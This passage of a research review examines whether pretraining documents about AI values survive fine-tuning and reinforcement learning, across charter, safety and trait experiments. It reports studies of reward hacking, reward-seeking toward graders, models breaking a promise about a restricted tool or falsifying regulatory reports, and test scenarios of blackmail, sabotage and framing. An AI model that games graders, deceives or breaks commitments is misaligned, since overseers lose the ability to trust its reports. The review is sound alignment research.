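With ambiguous examples, the documents seem to have a substantial effect only above a minimum model size. Fifty million tokens of documents barely affected the 4-billion-parameter model but raised charter choices by 43 points at 12 billion parameters and 36 points at 27 billion. Between the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models, the amount of text mattered more than the number of parameters.

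Training on 190 million tokens had a larger effect in GLM (53 points) than in the 27-billion-parameter model (32 points). The difference could be due to size, but GLM also comes from a different model family, and each figure comes from a single training run. Such runs are noisy. Four control runs at 27 billion parameters ranged from 26% to 43%, although they differed only in the amount of unrelated training text.

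### What 164 examples can undo

In the last column of the table, 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) favoured the cheapest crew over the charter's choice, and GLM's rate fell from 90% to 13%. Judging by the usual length of the examples, these 164 contained 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, roughly a thousandth of the charter text or less. Increasing the charter text to a billion tokens raised the rate only to 17%.

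This result is less strange than the token counts make it look. The 164 examples are the only evidence in the fine-tuning data about which motive the assistant should follow, because the other 8,028 fit both motives equally well, and all 164 favour profit. Someone who started with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the charter would also change their mind after a few such examples.

Baines and colleagues conclude that a tiny amount of conflicting data erases the effect of the documents. Their results support this at 12 and 27 billion parameters, where models with and without the documents ended up alike. In GLM, the gap between the two shrank from 53 points to 8, but about 38% of it remained when measured in log odds.

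The profit documents had a more durable effect on GLM. When 2% of the examples favoured the charter, the model trained on profit documents still chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, compared with 9% for the control. Only GLM, the largest model, showed this resistance, so resistance may grow with size. But about a tenth of the answers in this comparison were unreadable, and each model again had only one run.

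A developer who tested only in chat would have missed what the 164 examples changed. The two versions of GLM trained on charter documents, with and without those examples, showed about equal knowledge of the charter and were about equally likely to state a preference for following rules over making a profit.

Contrary examples did less damage when the rest of the fine-tuning data clearly demonstrated the intended behaviour. In the reproduction of *Model Spec Midtraining* with Qwen2.5-32B, replacing 2% of the examples with misaligned ones raised the misalignment rate from 6% to 31%. Without the documents, the same replacement produced a rate of 65%. At 20% misaligned examples, the documents no longer helped, and the rate reached 67%, the level of the original instruction-tuned model. Qwen3-32B did not return to its original level until 80% of the examples were misaligned.

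The original paper had reported more robustness. Its curve for Qwen2.5 began at about 50% misalignment, which left little room for it to rise. However, the starting rate was near 5% in both the paper's own headline result and the released model.

Later training data can also weaken the documents' effect without contradicting them. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that associate AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, while a model trained on questions and answers with similar content scored 40%. The documents contained 5.1 million tokens and the answers 0.19 million, so part of the advantage may come from the amount of text. The advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on 5,000 unrelated instructions. The effect of Tice and colleagues' aligned-AI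 documents persisted through 728 million tokens of neutral training, but their model had trained on about a thousand times as much document text.

### Rules that the examples leave out

A constitution would be most useful in situations that no training example covers. To test whether the documents help in such situations, Baines and colleagues omitted two of the charter's seven clauses from the fine-tuning examples, but the documents covered all seven. This time every example followed the charter, and models fully learned the five demonstrated clauses with or without the documents. On the two missing clauses, 190 million tokens of documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM and from 26% to 37% in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

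A second experiment used a fictional programming language, "Python 4". The documents described eight unusual rules, and the fine-tuning examples demonstrated four of them. The table shows how often models used the other four, before and after fine-tuning on 1,024 examples. In one series of models, the amount of document text grew in proportion to the number of parameters, while in the other, every model received 40 million tokens.

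| Model size | Text in proportion to size | Before → after | Same text at every size | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 22 million tokens | 48% → 9% | 40 million tokens | 39% → 8% |
| 31 billion | 56 million tokens | 60% → 24% | 40 million tokens | 49% → 26% |
| 110 billion | 200 million tokens | 75% → 50% | 40 million tokens | 41% → 11% |

Larger models retained more of the undemonstrated rules when they also received more text. When every model received 40 million tokens, the largest did about as badly as the smallest. If this pattern holds, a developer would need more specification text for a larger model, whereas the number of documents needed in the poisoning experiments was nearly constant regardless of model size. The extra text could be repeated text, since the 200 million tokens were 50 million tokens repeated four times.

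Fine-tuning reduced the use of the undemonstrated rules in every row, even though the fine-tuning data didn't label them as wrong. The models may have learned that Python 4 code looks like the fine-tuning examples, which never used those rules.

### Reinforcement learning instead of imitation

For reinforcement learning, Baines and colleagues needed a model that could already reason, so they trained a base model, Gemma 4 26B, on the documents and added the resulting parameter changes to the public chat version of Gemma. They then trained the resulting model on the ambiguous assignments.

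After supervised fine-tuning, charter documents raised the model's charter choices by 34 points according to the paper's main account, or 20 according to its full results table. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the gain was only 8 points, and models with and without the documents mostly chose the cheapest crew. When the model could reason first, the documents gave a moderate advantage that shrank slightly during training. The model often reasoned about ideas from the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, but still picked the cheapest crew.

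The control in these tests was trained on 50 million tokens and the charter model on 190 million, so the comparison isn't exact. Reinforcement learning also affected Python 4 differently. In a 31-billion-parameter model prepared in the same way, use of the undemonstrated rules rose to about 20% during training, while use of the demonstrated rules passed 70%.

In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report a more durable effect on a different behaviour, refusing harmful requests. They trained five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on about 200 million tokens each. The base model wrote this text itself. For each request, it wrote notes on the goal, relevant knowledge and possible consequences, followed by reasoning that led to an answer. About a quarter of the requests were unsafe.

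They then compared reinforcement learning on a mixture of safety and general tasks with reinforcement learning on general tasks alone. Leaving out the safety tasks lowered the final safety score by 13.2 points for an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model, but by only 1.4 points for the model with safety midtraining.

The effect also lasted through fine-tuning on general data at each of the three Qwen3 sizes. Midtraining lowered the attack success rate from 26.3% to 11.2% in the model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 13.6% to 7.6% with 4 billion, and from 11.6% to 5.1% with 8 billion. The reduction in percentage points was largest in the smallest model, but the odds of a successful attack fell by factors of 2.8, 1.9 and 2.4, which shows no clear trend with size. The comparison across sizes used only one amount of midtraining text.

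The reasoning examples worked better when used earlier in training. When Zhao and colleagues used them for ordinary fine-tuning of the 4-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate was 22.8%, no better than after standard fine-tuning. Using the same examples for midtraining lowered it to 7.5%.

### Nemotron models with up to 550 billion parameters

The largest models of known size in this line of research appear to be the Nemotron 3 models used by Geodesic Research. O'Brien and colleagues taught a 120-billion-parameter model to confine bad behaviour to a "quarantine" mode. They also varied the amount of text and the model size.

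The team trained nine 120-billion-parameter models on 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens of these documents. The smallest dose had little effect. The rate of harmful advice outside quarantine reached its minimum of 26% at 300 million tokens, then rose to 38% at 1.8 billion. Misalignment on broader tests rose from 19% to 26% over the same range. The team's main model, also trained on 300 million tokens, had a harmful advice rate of 21%. This suggests that repeated runs can differ by about 5 points, which is less than the 12-point rise in harmful advice at the highest dose.

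O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn restrictions poorly. Every document describes misbehaviour and limits it to one mode, so with enough text the misbehaviour may become more salient than the limit. Documents that describe only good behaviour might not have this problem. In the charter experiments, GLM's result levelled off between 190 million and a billion tokens but did not get worse.

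The method's unreliable results at 30 and 550 billion parameters came from reusing the settings that O'Brien and colleagues had tuned at 120 billion. At 550 billion, the method still significantly reduced broad misalignment but had little effect on harmful advice. These tests don't show how strong the effect would be with settings tuned for each model. O'Brien has written elsewhere that researchers still need to find out whether self-fulfilling misalignment becomes stronger or weaker in larger models.

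How much the documents' content matters may also change with model size. At 120 billion parameters, documents about unsafe behaviour in quarantine generally worked better than documents in which quarantine had a harmless effect, such as making the AI talk about baking. At 550 billion, documents about safe behaviour worked about as well as documents about unsafe behaviour.

These documents teach a boundary rather than a set of values, so they are only indirect evidence about constitutions. *Constitutional midtraining*, the earlier study of a 120-billion-parameter model, provides more direct evidence. Baines and colleagues summarise its results as positive in several settings but weaker when the model has to resist pressure or conflict after fine-tuning.

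### Reasons and worked examples

Anthropic's experiments with conversations give the best evidence that reasons matter. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| An AI agent avoids a harmful action in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
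| Similar scenarios, with more explicit ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| More data of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| An assistant advises users on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice conversations barely resemble the test, but they worked as well as a dataset with 28 times as much data that closely resembles it. Their quality depended on a final step, in which a model rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%, so some of the benefit may come from better answers in general, not only from better reasons.

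Removing worked examples from the charter documents cut their effect to about a third. Baines and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 50 million tokens that described and explained the charter but included no worked assignments. After ambiguous fine-tuning, the model chose the charter's crew 37% of the time, compared with 65% for the usual mixture of explanations and examples and 22% for the control. In poisoned pretraining data, by contrast, stated rules had worked much better than demonstrations.

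The Anthropic and charter experiments are compatible. Adding reasons helped in Anthropic's conversations, which always showed the right action, while removing the actions hurt in the charter documents, which always contained explanations. Kutasov and colleagues' impression is that combining principles with demonstrations works best. Their stories do this, because the narrator can describe a character's choice and the thinking behind it.

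The kind of reason may matter less than whether the documents show how to apply it. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on three constitutions with the same five rules. One gave no reasons, one said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from support for America. The models could repeat these reasons when asked about their choices. But after reinforcement learning that rewarded breaking a rule, the three versions differed little.

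This is a weak test of explained values, because the third constitution tells the model to avoid harm on the grounds that America's lead in AI depends on trust. That reason would no longer apply whenever causing harm seemed good for America. Khursheed and colleagues also describe a result from *Model Spec Midtraining*, in which a specification that explained the values behind its rules made models less likely to reinterpret those rules to justify breaking them.

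### Content, later training or size

In these experiments, changing the content of the documents or the later training often mattered more than changing model size. Removing the worked examples lowered the 12-billion-parameter model's score by 28 points, and 164 contrary examples lowered GLM's by 77. With the text held at 50 million tokens, going from 12 to 27 billion parameters changed the documents' effect by only 7 points. Size still matters at the lower end, since the 4-billion-parameter model learned nothing useful from the charter documents.

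The amount of text does not explain OpenAI's null result, because OpenAI used 340 million tokens and Anthropic saw a benefit from 14 million tokens of stories. It is less clear whether content explains it. OpenAI's documents narrated choices while Anthropic's explained a constitution, but OpenAI's also gave the AI's reasons for avoiding the other action. The later training differed too, since OpenAI left out safety training and Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness.

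Zhao and colleagues provide a rough test of how much that later training matters. They trained Qwen3 models on about 1.3 billion tokens of documents by Tice and colleagues, the source of OpenAI's documents, and then varied the fine-tuning data. In the table, the number before each slash is the attack success rate with the documents, and the number after it is the rate without them.

| Model size | Half of the fine-tuning data is about safety | None of it is about safety |
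|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 12.3% / 17.2% | 28.0% / 26.3% |
| 4 billion | 7.3% / 10.8% | 14.5% / 13.6% |
| 8 billion | 4.6% / 12.6% | 18.0% / 11.6% |

At all three sizes, the models with the documents did better when later training included safety examples and worse when it did not. The comparison is imperfect because the fine-tuning answers came from different models and the test measures refusal of harmful requests, which the documents were not written to improve. Even so, whether the documents look useful at a given model size can depend on the later training data.

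## What more reinforcement learning does to a pretrained tendency

Commercial models go through far more reinforcement learning than the models in most of the experiments described so far. Whether a pretrained tendency survives depends on how much of this training the model gets and which behaviour it rewards. A short calculation for a simplified case shows how these two factors combine.

### How much reinforcement learning models receive

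Olmo 3's post-training was much shorter than its base training, but some developers now use more compute for post-training than for pretraining. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* describes one such case, a coding model built by scaling reinforcement learning 20 times further than before on the same pretrained model.

Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, judges that, on balance, reinforcement learning now uses more compute than pretraining. Lambert gives the example of Beam, a model that the company Reflection pretrained on 6,144 GPUs for just under four weeks, then trained with reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GPUs of the same type for four weeks. The reinforcement learning took at least 1.7 times as much GPU time, but much of that time went into generating more than 100 million attempts at tasks rather than updating the model. Comparing GPU-hours therefore overstates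 how much reinforcement learning changes a model relative to pretraining.

Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring what extra compute achieves. They fitted an S-shaped curve, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives in a later update as

r(C) = r₀ + (A − r₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

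Here r₀ is the reward before training, A the ceiling, C the compute and C_mid the compute that produces half of the total gain. B sets how steeply the reward rises. If B is 1, a run with ten times C_mid achieves 91% of the gain and one with a hundred times C_mid achieves 99%. In a run of 100,000 GPU-hours on an 8-billion-parameter model, the reward closely followed a curve extrapolated from the earlier part of the run. A larger model using 17 billion parameters per token matched the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the compute.

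These curves plot success on rewarded tasks. They don't show what happens to a tendency that doesn't affect the reward. A model's behaviour could also keep changing after its reward has levelled off.

### The simplest model

Many methods of reinforcement learning include a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which is the model's distribution over actions before this training begins. Suppose that in some situation a model can take an aligned action A or a misaligned action M. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

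Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a))

The first sum is the average reward. The second measures the distance from the starting policy π₀, and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to the other gains nothing. This requires r(a) − β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) to have the same value for both actions, which gives

log(π(A)/π(M)) = log(π₀(A)/π₀(M)) + (r(A) − r(M))/β

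The final log-odds are the starting log-odds plus the difference in reward divided by the penalty strength. Pretraining affects the first term, and reinforcement learning determines the second.

Two base models from Tice and colleagues serve as realistic starting points. The one pretrained without the documents about aligned AI made the aligned choice 55% of the time, and the one pretrained with them did so 91% of the time. The table shows what the formula predicts for these two models, where one unit is a reward difference of β.

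| Reward favours | Start at 55% aligned | Start at 91% aligned | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aligned action by 1 unit | 77% | 96% | 20 |
| Neither action | 55% | 91% | 36 |
| The misaligned action by 1 unit | 31% | 79% | 48 |
| The misaligned action by 5 units | 0.8% | 6% | 6 |

In every row, the odds of an aligned choice are about 8 times higher for the model with the documents. But as the reward for misaligned actions increases, the effect of pretraining in percentage points first grows and then almost vanishes. An agent that behaves well 6% of the time rather than 0.8% would do little to reassure a developer.

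A 5-unit advantage can come from a small difference in reward. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.01, a misaligned action has this advantage when it earns only 0.05 more on average. A shortcut would earn that much more if it passed an automatic check slightly more often than honest work does.

### Training without a penalty

Developers often leave out the penalty or reset the starting policy to the current one during training. With resets, the shifts add up, so five rounds that each favour the misaligned action by 1 unit have the same effect as one round that favours it by 5.

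In the limiting case, an idealised update without an overall penalty, every step is a tiny round. If each step moves the log-odds by 0.01 towards the misaligned action, the model that starts at 91% reaches 55% after about 211 steps. From then on, it follows the same path as the model that started at 55%, 211 steps behind. This fixed delay, which comes from the documents, matters a great deal in a run of 500 steps but hardly at all in one of 5,000.

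Ordinary policy-gradient training, which strengthens sampled actions that earn above-average reward, overcomes a strong prior more slowly than the idealised update does. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* explains why. Each action's logit changes in proportion to both its probability and its advantage over the average reward, so training strengthens a rare action slowly because the model rarely tries it. With two actions and a constant difference in reward, the log-odds change at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the aligned action. That probability then takes about 7 times as long to fall to 50% from 99% as from 91%, and about 70 times as long from 99.9%. Under the idealised update, it takes only 2 and 3 times as long.

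The delay still ends with more training. In one of Geodesic's simulations, faithful work succeeds 80% of the time and a hack always earns full reward. If the hack starts out unlikely enough, the model first learns to work faithfully, then switches to the hack as training continues. When each update uses only a few sampled attempts, some runs that would otherwise have stayed faithful for the whole simulation try the hack early by chance and learn it.

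### Two behaviours with the same reward

The penalty keeps the ratio between the probabilities of two equally rewarded actions where pretraining left it. Without the penalty, that ratio can change during training. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a model that chooses among several fixed policies. Under continuous policy-gradient training, the probability of every policy with less than the highest reward falls to zero. If several policies share the highest reward, the one that starts out most likely gains on the others for as long as training continues.

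For example, suppose a model fails a task 80% of the time, succeeds by an honest method 12% of the time and succeeds by a deceptive method 8% of the time. Both methods earn the same reward. By the time failures have fallen to 1%, the equations give about 89% for the honest method and 10% for the deceptive one. The honest method was more likely at the start, so it received larger updates, which increased its lead. If the two starting rates were swapped, the deceptive method would end at about 89%.

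More reinforcement learning could increase the effect of pretraining data in this way. A small change in the data matters most if it changes which of two equally successful behaviours starts out more common. The same growth could also hide a difference between two models. A model with 55 aligned successes for every 45 misaligned ones would become more aligned, and so would a model with 91 for every 9.

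Geodesic applies the same reasoning to a model's motives. An assistant that fixes a bug to help the user and one that fixes it to please the grader produce the same code and earn the same reward. Training on such tasks therefore doesn't favor either motive, so the balance of motives before reinforcement learning could determine which comes to dominate. Geodesic presents this as an intuition, not as evidence about language models.

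### What the calculation leaves out

The penalised formula assumes that training reaches the best policy, that rewards stay fixed and that the model can change its behaviour in one situation without changing it elsewhere. Real training stops before reaching that policy, and graders make mistakes that models learn to exploit. A neural network also uses the same parameters in many situations, so a reward in one can change behaviour in another.

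Applying the formula to an average rate also treats models as the same when they can respond differently to reinforcement learning. A model that chooses the aligned action 91% of the time might have a 91% chance of doing so in every situation, or it might always do so in 91 situations out of 100 and never in the other 9. The second model takes only one action in any given situation, so sampling would give reinforcement learning no alternative to strengthen.

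The constant odds ratio also doesn't match the results from Tice and colleagues. Their models moved closer together during SFT and DPO, even though DPO optimises the same kind of penalised objective. The constant ratio is better used as a reference point than as a forecast.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning in chess

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied model size, pretraining data and reinforcement learning in one pipeline, which no study of alignment data has done. They used chess so that they could control everything the models read. They pretrained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on synthetic reasoning, and then ran reinforcement learning on puzzles with checkable solutions.

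For a given amount of reinforcement learning, the loss at the end of pretraining predicted final performance well. The slope of the reward curve also increased roughly in proportion to the number of pretraining tokens, so models with more pretraining learned faster from the puzzles. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. Rush likewise reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that a lower pretraining loss led to better results after reinforcement learning in Cursor's next coding model.

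These findings are about skill rather than values. Knowing more about chess helps a model earn reward, so reinforcement learning strengthens what pretraining taught. A tendency to be honest may raise the reward, lower it or make no difference, depending on the task and the grader. If models with more pretraining also learn misaligned shortcuts faster, the advantage from alignment documents would shrink with scale.

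On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning strengthened correct moves that the fine-tuned model already preferred, while on hard puzzles it brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent. In the penalised formula, an action that starts at 0.1% ends at 96% if its reward is 10 units higher than that of the alternatives. Making a misaligned action rare before reinforcement learning is therefore not enough to keep it rare if it earns a high reward and the model can still find it.

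The kind of pretraining data seems to matter as well. In *RL Excursions during Pre-training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from different points in pretraining. On harder problems, targeted changes to the pretraining data affected the success of reinforcement learning more than model scale did. *Select and Improve* (2026) suggests one reason. Reinforcement learning can teach a model which strategies from its pretraining data to use for which problems, so data with more varied strategies gives it more to select from. Both results again concern reasoning ability.

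### Learning what the grader rewards

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a tendency developers did not intend to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied reward-seeking, in which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader wants. The study tested checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 on capabilities, without safety training.

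They made two copies of each checkpoint and fine-tuned them on synthetic documents with opposite claims. In one example, the first copy read that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while another authority prefers ordinary loops. The second copy read the reverse. The grader gap is

rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate of comprehensions in the second copy

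If the first copy used comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that followed the other authority instead of the grader would have a negative gap. Comparing two opposed copies cancels out any general increase in comprehensions caused only by exposure to text about them.

The gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, even when the opposing authority was the user or OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gaps stayed small and comparatively flat, so the later checkpoints did not simply become more obedient to everyone. The method also worked on a model known to cheat for reward, since training gpt-oss-120b to cheat raised its average gap from 33 to 86 points.

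The same change affected honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the task. The documents' claims about the grader had much more influence on whether the model kept its promise at the late checkpoint than at the early one. A test of whether the model would falsify regulatory reports gave a similar result. Such a model could score well on honesty when it believes that honesty earns reward, and behave differently when it doesn't.

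Documents about graders thus affected behaviour more after more reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues added the documents after that training, so they did not test pretraining data. But a model that pursues reward more strongly has more use for anything in its training data about what earns reward, so such text could become more influential as post-training grows.

The trend may not appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3 before and after RLVR and did not find the effect. Olmo's reinforcement learning may have been too short or too different from o3's to produce it.

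### Why varied training may favour general strategies

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) develops Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and tests it empirically in several training pipelines. The framework predicts that, with compute held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

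The idealised update gives a rough idea of why. Suppose a model trains on 100 kinds of task, each with its own narrow trick, and the training is enough to raise a strategy's log-odds by 10 if the strategy earns reward on every task. Each trick helps on only 1% of the tasks, so its log-odds rise by 0.1. A general strategy, such as working out what the grader checks, gains the full 10, so it can overtake tricks that started out almost 20,000 times as likely. With only one kind of task, the trick and the general strategy would both gain 10, and the trick would remain more likely.

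*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with an earlier toy model. In that model, making reward-seeking less likely at the start can delay its rise, but enough added task variety still makes it dominant. On a log-log plot of initial likelihood against task variety, the boundary between where reward-seeking dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line. If that holds for language models, the pretraining data needed to prevent reward-seeking would depend on the variety of later training as well as its length.

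Like seeking reward, trying to do what the user intended works across environments, and it earns just as much wherever the grader judges correctly. With accurate graders, training on varied environments would eliminate narrow tricks, but the starting policy would determine which of the two general strategies the model learns. Where graders reward mistakes or shortcuts, reward-seeking earns more. In this simplified account, better graders would therefore make pretraining data about good AI behaviour more useful.

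### Rewarding good behaviour directly

Developers can also change what they reward. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded an OpenAI model for fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They used synthetic conversations covering twelve fields. In one conversation, a user asks whether a medical trial the model cited is real, and a good answer withdraws the claim instead of inventing support for it.

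These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement-learning data, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard mixture. A comparison model started from the same point and trained with the same compute on the standard mixture alone. The trait data raised the average score on new conversations of the same kind from 0.406 to 0.607.

The trained model also improved well beyond those conversations. It did better on 44 of 53 independent tests, on subjects including deception, reward hacking and health advice, and its average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. In a separate experiment, the 5% consisted only of health conversations, and the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health. The team had not first trained the model on synthetic documents about the target behaviour, so reinforcement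 learning can produce broad changes without them.

It is less certain whether the traits last. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that prompts asking the model to adopt a harmful character had less effect after the trait training, while prompts for helpful behaviour worked as well as before. When they fine-tuned a trait-trained model on bad medical advice, it lost much less alignment on unrelated tests than a comparison model did. But the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so some or all of the protection might come from ordinary reinforcement learning, as the team acknowledges. They did not test whether the traits survive a long period of further reinforcement learning that rewards something else.

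In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results, including the resistance to harmful prompts, with the open model GPT-OSS-20B. The effects were much weaker in the other models they tried. They suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for those models and that newer models have less room to improve.

In the log-odds model, trait data changes the reward term and alignment documents change the starting term. A developer who can reliably reward a behaviour may therefore not need pretraining to supply it, although a better start could still save time. Alignment documents are more clearly useful when no grader can recognise the behaviour the developer wants.

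### The tendencies that reward leaves alone

A pretrained tendency should persist when changing it would not increase the reward. This can happen because the relevant situation never occurs in training, as with the backdoor that survived RLVR on tasks without its trigger, or because the tendency concerns a motive or style that the grader cannot observe. Longer training should weaken a tendency that reduces reward, and it may produce a rewarded tendency whether or not pretraining did. The weak effect of the documents in OpenAI's midtraining test does not show which of these cases applied, because training on reasoning tasks could have left a general disposition unchanged or changed it indirectly.

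Such indirect changes are the main reason it is hard to predict what will last. Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer as one of two characters, with equal probability. "Alice" answered school science questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the opposite. The team then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, but only on questions labelled A. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 40% to 63%, but when the same questions were labelled B, it fell from 40% to zero.

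The refusals spread even though no training example had rewarded one, because they belonged to a character that was rewarded for other things. The same pattern appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The researchers had deliberately built this link into the model, and tendencies from ordinary pretraining may be less closely linked. But training on health conversations also improved results on tests unrelated to health, which suggests that such links also exist in models where nobody built them in.

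More reinforcement learning on more kinds of tasks changes more tendencies, either directly or through such links. The effect of alignment documents should therefore shrink where graders reward different behaviour from what the documents encourage. It could last, or even grow, for motives that earn the same reward as their alternatives. Geodesic Research considers the strength of this effect on motives largely untested.
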